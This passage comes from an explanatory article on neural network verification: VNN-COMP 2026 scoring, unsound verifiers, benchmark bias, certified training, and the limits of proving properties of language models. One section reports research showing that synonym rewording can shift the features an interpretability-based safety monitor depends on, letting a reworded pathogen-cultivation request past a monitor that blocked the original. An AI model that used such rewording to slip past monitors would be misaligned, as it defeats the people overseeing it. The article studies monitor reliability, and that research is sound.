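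Ladner and colleagues don't explain the other tools' errors. Most of those errors are on the safeNLP benchmark, including 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 and 54 of nnenum's 58. The published count also combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The difference matters to users because they can catch a bad counterexample immediately by running the network on it, while a false proof can go unnoticed.

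α,β-CROWN's single error was probably of the harmless kind. No other tool answered that instance, so an UNSAT verdict would have gone unchallenged, which leaves an invalid counterexample as the likely explanation. NeuralSAT's errors were more expensive. If it had answered "unknown" each time, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

Perhaps the largest problem in the 2026 results doesn't show up in the error count. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, answered UNSAT on all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, taking about a second for each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them and Vibecheck 111. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT got the full 100 points. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

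ACT's score on the transformer benchmark seems more likely to reflect a bug than an exceptional method. A program that printed UNSAT without analyzing the network would have scored the same. The benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with counterexamples that an attack could find, and they warn that this version may fail to reveal unsound tools. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that another tool, Marabou, was unsound on the transformer benchmark. Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

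Leaving out ACT's result would raise α,β-CROWN's score by 38 points and Vibecheck's by 35, but would not change the order of the top four.

### When is a counterexample valid?

The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it in ONNX Runtime. Because computers round, a result almost exactly on the boundary can fall on either side. Some tools also reported network outputs that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The organisers decided to ignore the reported outputs and recompute them from the inputs.

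In 2025 the organisers found that a counterexample could hold on one machine and fail on another. Kaulen and colleagues published results under two scoring schemes. The ranking was the same under both, except that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

Earlier editions had allowed counterexamples to violate the conditions by a small tolerance. This changes the problem, because a property can be true as written and false once the conditions are relaxed. In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set. They ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and sorted the results into three groups:

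- If the output met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct, and it refuted any UNSAT verdict on that instance.
- If the output missed them by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its 10 points, but the counterexample could not be used against other tools.
- Anything else was an error.

Contradictory answers can still both earn full points. For example, if the toy network from the previous section had a smaller constant, so that f(x) = 0.5|x| + 0.00005, the property f(x) > 0 would be true, and a tool that proved it would get 10 points. A tool that returned x = 0 as a counterexample would also get 10, because 0.00005 is within the tolerance. The rule avoids penalizing tools for rounding, but it sometimes rewards a wrong answer.

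The check also runs on the processor of each team's chosen machine, so the same borderline input could in principle pass for one team and fail for another. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and say it makes borderline decisions reproducible but still dependent on the software and hardware.

Rounding also affects proofs, and the organisers do not rerun those. PyRAT's developers promise that its proofs account for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but make no such promise for graphics processors.

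### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks address the lack of known answers. Edoardo Manino, another of the organisers, built SAT ReLU from 100 random logic formulas, half of which have a solution. He turned each formula into a network using a construction similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof, with a second output that excludes inputs other than 0 and 1. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA got 99 right and one wrong, and SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

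Unlike ordinary benchmarks, SoundnessBench deliberately hides counterexamples. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues introduced the idea in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024). They trained networks to have known counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Any UNSAT verdict on such an instance exposes a bug in the verifier, and they found bugs in leading verifiers this way.

The 2026 version of the benchmark has 60 instances. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, n2v (Vanderbilt's Python successor to NNV) found 14, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. NeuralSAT had eight errors. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, solved the most instances, but its one error reduced its score to 83, behind Vibecheck's 100.

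Both benchmarks use small, simple networks, so a clean result gives little evidence about the code that handles transformers, where ACT's verdicts look doubtful. The organisers didn't use the known answers for scoring in 2026, but they plan to explore doing so.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A more general solution is to require evidence for UNSAT verdicts as well. Omri Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to produce such evidence in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). For the original toy network, the evidence would be the split of the interval at zero and the multiplier of 0.5 that branch and bound used to get a lower bound of 0.25 in each case.

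The certificate consists of that split and the two multipliers. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the bound in each case is positive. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split or the multipliers.

For a real network, the certificate is a tree with such a calculation at the end of every branch. The checker can be much simpler than a verifier with optimised code for graphics processors, which makes it easier to trust. But the certificate can be very large when the search has millions of branches. The fastest tools also compute their bounds in rounded arithmetic, while a strict checker needs exact inequalities. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe making them mandatory as a long-term goal.

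### Tuning and conflicts of interest

Teams know most of the benchmarks well before the final run, and several adjust their tools to each one. NNV's developers say they tailor its method to the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and tells users to use the main version for anything else. But NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without any tuning. The ranking therefore reflects both the tool and its developers' skill at configuring it, so an ordinary user may get worse results. The organisers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future editions.

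They also have interests of their own. Six of the nine authors of the 2026 report belong to teams that entered tools, and those teams account for seven of the thirteen entries, including Vibecheck. None of the nine is on the α,β-CROWN team. In 2024 the connection was closer, because the α,β-CROWN team thanked Christopher Brix, the lead author of that year's report, for his part in developing the verifier. (It added that he had not worked directly on any of the competition's benchmarks.)

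The team behind α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in that year's regular track, one of them with collaborators at Northeastern University. Without those seven, α,β-CROWN would still have won, with 1,700 points to Vibecheck's 1,632. It got the maximum score on all 17 benchmarks that other people proposed, and lost points only on those from its own team.

The seven benchmarks do widen its lead over other tools. PyRAT averaged 84 points on the 17 benchmarks and 54 on the seven. This may not be deliberate, since teams naturally propose the kinds of networks that they work on and that their tools support. Proposing a benchmark also does not guarantee success, as CORA came eighth on the one its own team designed.

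A subtler bias can arise when a benchmark's proposer uses α,β-CROWN to choose the instances. Kaulen did this for a set of 60 difficult image-classification problems, taking 42 that α,β-CROWN had solved within 1,000 seconds and 18 that it had not. So at most 18 of the 60 could be problems that another tool solves easily but α,β-CROWN could not solve in that time.

To guard against favouritism, the participants vote on the benchmarks, the organisers run every tool on rented machines, and the installation scripts, raw results and scoring scripts are public. Outsiders can recompute the scores and rerun most of the tools. These measures make it hard to manipulate the results unnoticed, but they can't show how the tools would perform on problems nobody had prepared for.

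In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), Matthias König and colleagues at Leiden University assembled 79 networks and compared verifiers on local robustness. They ran the tools as a practitioner would, without developers adapting them to each benchmark. They found that no single verifier was best on every kind of instance, and that combining several could be more efficient than relying on one.

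In the 2026 competition, by contrast, α,β-CROWN had or shared the best score on 21 of 24 benchmarks. The Leiden study used older versions of the tools, so part of the difference may be real progress. Tuning probably explains some of it too. Someone choosing a verifier for a new network would do better to try several leading tools on it than to rely on the overall ranking.

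## What do the verified networks and properties show about AI safety?

A verifier scores the same for disproving a property as for proving it, but the difference is crucial for safety. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on eight of the 30 benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
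| ViT | classifies small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | classifies road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| safeNLP | classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collins RUL | predicts wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| lsnc | stabilises a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
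| cersyve | certifies that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| TLL | none (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled every safeNLP property, and 61% of them were false. This benchmark is about chatbots. One of its two classifiers recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence that a classifier should recognise, the proposers generated variants with misspellings, changed words and new phrasings. They used a language model to represent each variant as 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains all these points. The property requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box. A proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase can land outside the box. Counterexamples are hard to interpret too, because no sentence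 may correspond to them.

The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The property is local robustness with ε = 1/255, or one step on the colour scale. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the instances, but the team had already removed those that were easy to prove or disprove, so the figure doesn't apply to test images in general. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof of robustness doesn't mean they are good classifiers.

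Some of the properties are very narrow. MetaRoom, a benchmark on object recognition by indoor robots, tests whether the classification stays the same when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by around 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The properties allow anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values to change, and the three slow ones presumably allow more change. If only one pixel can change, the inputs of most neurons hardly change, so few ReLUs are unstable and the verifier has little to split.

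The TLL networks, which have up to 67 million parameters, are easier still. They have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. SobolBox, which samples inputs and can't prove anything, gave the right answer on all 32 instances.

Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply numbers that all depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, a verifier that treats x·x as the product of two unrelated numbers gets a range from −1 to 1, although a square is never negative. Attention layers contain many such products and then apply softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Each step adds to the overestimate. The traffic-sign networks are hard for a different reason. They round their internal values to +1 or −1, which introduces jumps, and no tool proved any property of them.

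### Certified training and its cost

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. In ordinary training, the loss measures the error on each training image. In certified training, it also includes an upper bound on the error over the whole box of radius ε around the image, usually from interval arithmetic. The method behind six of the competition's image classifiers, which De Palma and colleagues described in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), mixes two such terms:

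loss = (1 − λ) · (error on an attacked image) + λ · (interval bound on the error).

A larger λ gives networks that are easier to verify but usually less accurate. The toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.25 shows why. Its output is always positive, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.25, so certified training would penalise it. Raising the constant above 0.5 would make the bound positive, and the verifier would not have to split anything. But it would also change the network's output everywhere, even though that output was already positive.

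Konstantin Kaulen trained the six classifiers for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
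| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The smaller network classifies 57% of images correctly, and is guaranteed to be robust on only 35% when ε = 8/255, a change of about 3% of the colour range. Most of that gap comes from the roughly 20% of images that the network classifies correctly but that have a counterexample nearby. Timeouts account for only 1.34 points, so faster verifiers would hardly help.

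At ε = 2/255 the verifier matters more. The wide network appears less robust than the smaller one, with 60% certified accuracy against 66%. If every undecided property were true, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the smaller network's 72.6%, so the results don't establish which is more robust. In total, verification timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

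### Small components in aircraft and control systems

Verification is most promising where the network is small and engineers can write down what it must do. The Collins RUL networks, for example, estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings, which helps airlines schedule maintenance. Some properties limit how far the estimate can move when between 2 and 16 readings are off by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction as readings change, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 instances. The 17 false properties are also useful, because each comes with an input that violates it, which engineers can examine.

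The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in 2023, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. But Collins describes its benchmark as a use case for "future avionics systems", so the benchmark is better evidence of industrial interest than of current use in aircraft.

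Control systems allow a stronger kind of guarantee. The lsnc benchmark uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state of a quadrotor a number that behaves roughly like energy. If V falls at every step from every state in a region around the target, the quadrotor can't drift away. The verifier has to prove that V falls in a single step from every state in a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which gives a guarantee about the whole flight. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, while no other tool settled more than nine.

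The cersyve properties cover the entire state space of a control task. They include forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. These properties are much closer to what people usually mean by safety than robustness to small changes in pixels is. The proposers supplied an initial certificate and a fine-tuned one for each task. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 certificates and refuted the other six, which would be consistent with fine-tuning having repaired the initial ones.

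### From a verified network to a safe system

Even the quadrotor proof depends on a simplification. To make the problem manageable for the tools, the proposers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. If a real quadrotor moves differently than that network predicts, the guarantee may fail. The nn4sys proposers also simplified their problem. Real learned database indexes use a tree of networks, in which the first network selects the second, but many tools can't handle this selection, so the proposers trained one larger network instead.

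Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call part of this problem the embedding gap. A program that deals with objects such as aircraft or sentences has to convert them to and from the lists of numbers its network uses, and a proof about the numbers is useful only if the conversion code is also correct. The paper also raises concerns about rounding in deployed networks. Several co-authors, including Taylor Johnson and Edoardo Manino, also organise VNN-COMP.

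The 2026 results show the rounding problem. The extended track had 50 instances on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance was reported as both proved and refuted. The tolerance rule allows this, but an engineer would still need to know which result is correct.

The best response to the system gap is to verify the whole loop, in which a controller's output changes the state of the car or aircraft and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Closed-loop tools start with a set of possible states, compute a set that contains every state one step later, and repeat. If none of these sets contains a collision state, the system is safe for that number of steps. But the sets can also include states the system can't reach, and these overestimates accumulate until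 the sets may be too large to prove anything. CORA and NNV support this analysis, and ARCH-COMP, a separate competition for verifying computer-controlled physical systems, has a category for control loops that include neural networks. For the software around the network, Cordeiro and colleagues point to Vehicle, a specification language that can pass a verified network property to the proof assistant Agda for use in a larger proof.

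### How far verification has got with language models

The networks verified in VNN-COMP are far smaller than the AI systems that worry most safety researchers. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is among the largest language models that anyone has tried to verify from input to output.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. GPT-2 represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers called an embedding. They let each number in the prompt's embeddings vary within a small range and bounded the effect on the model. On the 355-million-parameter version, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples had found none in 91% of cases, so the property may also hold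 in many of the uncertified cases.

The boxes extend only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so they contain no other text that a user could type. The results for the whole model also fall short of a strict proof. Zhang and colleagues approximate the network near the prompt with a linear function. Their certificates depend on an upper limit on the approximation error, which they estimate from samples and double for GPT-2. They searched for counterexamples to the certificates and found none, but sampling can miss the worst case. They also derived a limit that is certain to hold. On a small test transformer, it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, which suggests that a rigorous version would certify far less.

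Text is also a difficult input because prompts with similar meanings don't form a box that a verifier can treat as a single set, as similar images do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every one. VNN-COMP tools handle even larger numbers of images because they can read the network's weights and don't have to check each image in a box separately.

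Engineering can relax some of the practical limits. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) addresses the memory limit by spreading bound propagation over several graphics processors. The NeuralSAT team has proposed ZonoGPT, a method for large GPT models. But more memory doesn't make loose bounds tighter. In *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) regard formal verification of modern language models as computationally infeasible and estimate robustness from samples instead. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex, so this judgment comes from within the verification field.

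The safeNLP proposers suggest the more modest approach of using small verified classifiers to filter what reaches a larger system. This seems the most realistic use for current tools, though the filter would still depend on the unverified language model that supplies its 30 input numbers.

### Harms without a formal definition

Even a faster verifier would need a property to verify, which defines the set of acceptable outputs. Nobody knows how to write down that set for "the model never deceives its user", because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another, depending on the facts, what the user knows and what the model represents internally.

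Even for image classifiers, the property usually verified is a substitute for the one people want. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but that set usually has no precise definition. Researchers therefore use small regions around known examples. A self-driving car can encounter fog or a sign covered in stickers, and those regions are unlikely to include either.

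One reply is to specify something narrower, such as a rule that an AI agent never sends a payment without approval, though ordinary software can enforce many such rules without any proof about the network. Another reply is to define properties over the model's internal computation. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried a version of this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a second network that imitates one of its layers and has features with readable labels. A safety monitor could use those labels only if the imitation stays accurate when the prompt changes.

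Ladner and Althoff give an example in which replacing a word with a synonym changes the main features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. A monitor that blocked the original request would let the reworded one through. They used a verifier to bound the difference between the imitation and the real layer over a set of synonyms, one layer at a time. With special training, they cut the proven bound for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest, partly because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of prompts after a single synonym replacement.

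This work turns the vague question of whether an interpretation is trustworthy into a property that a verifier can check. But it doesn't define deception, and a monitor that can rely on only two or three of 20 features offers little protection.

### Verifying plans and code instead of weights

Other researchers want proofs about an AI system's outputs, which may be much simpler than the system itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Reluplex co-creator Clark Barrett, propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's proposals against both. For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid together with a proof that no line overloads in the model. As with UNSAT certificates, the checker would not need to know how the AI found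 its answer.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), suggesting that AI could extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification. The code would then run instead of the network. Tegmark and others tested the extraction step in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), where an automated method turned small networks into Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. Extracting everything a language model has learned would be much harder, and much of it may have no short program. Ladner and Althoff's results are also discouraging, since even an imitation of a single layer can fail when one word changes.

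Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that both proposals promise too much. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. The dangers people fear most involve biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model well enough. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions precisely enough, even with a good model.

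Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the world model, and they want models that include their own uncertainty. This approach is reasonable for a power grid, where engineers know the physics and can add safety margins, but it is much weaker for a system that talks to millions of people. Better automated theorem proving would make the proofs easier to produce, but it would not supply an accurate model of how those people respond.
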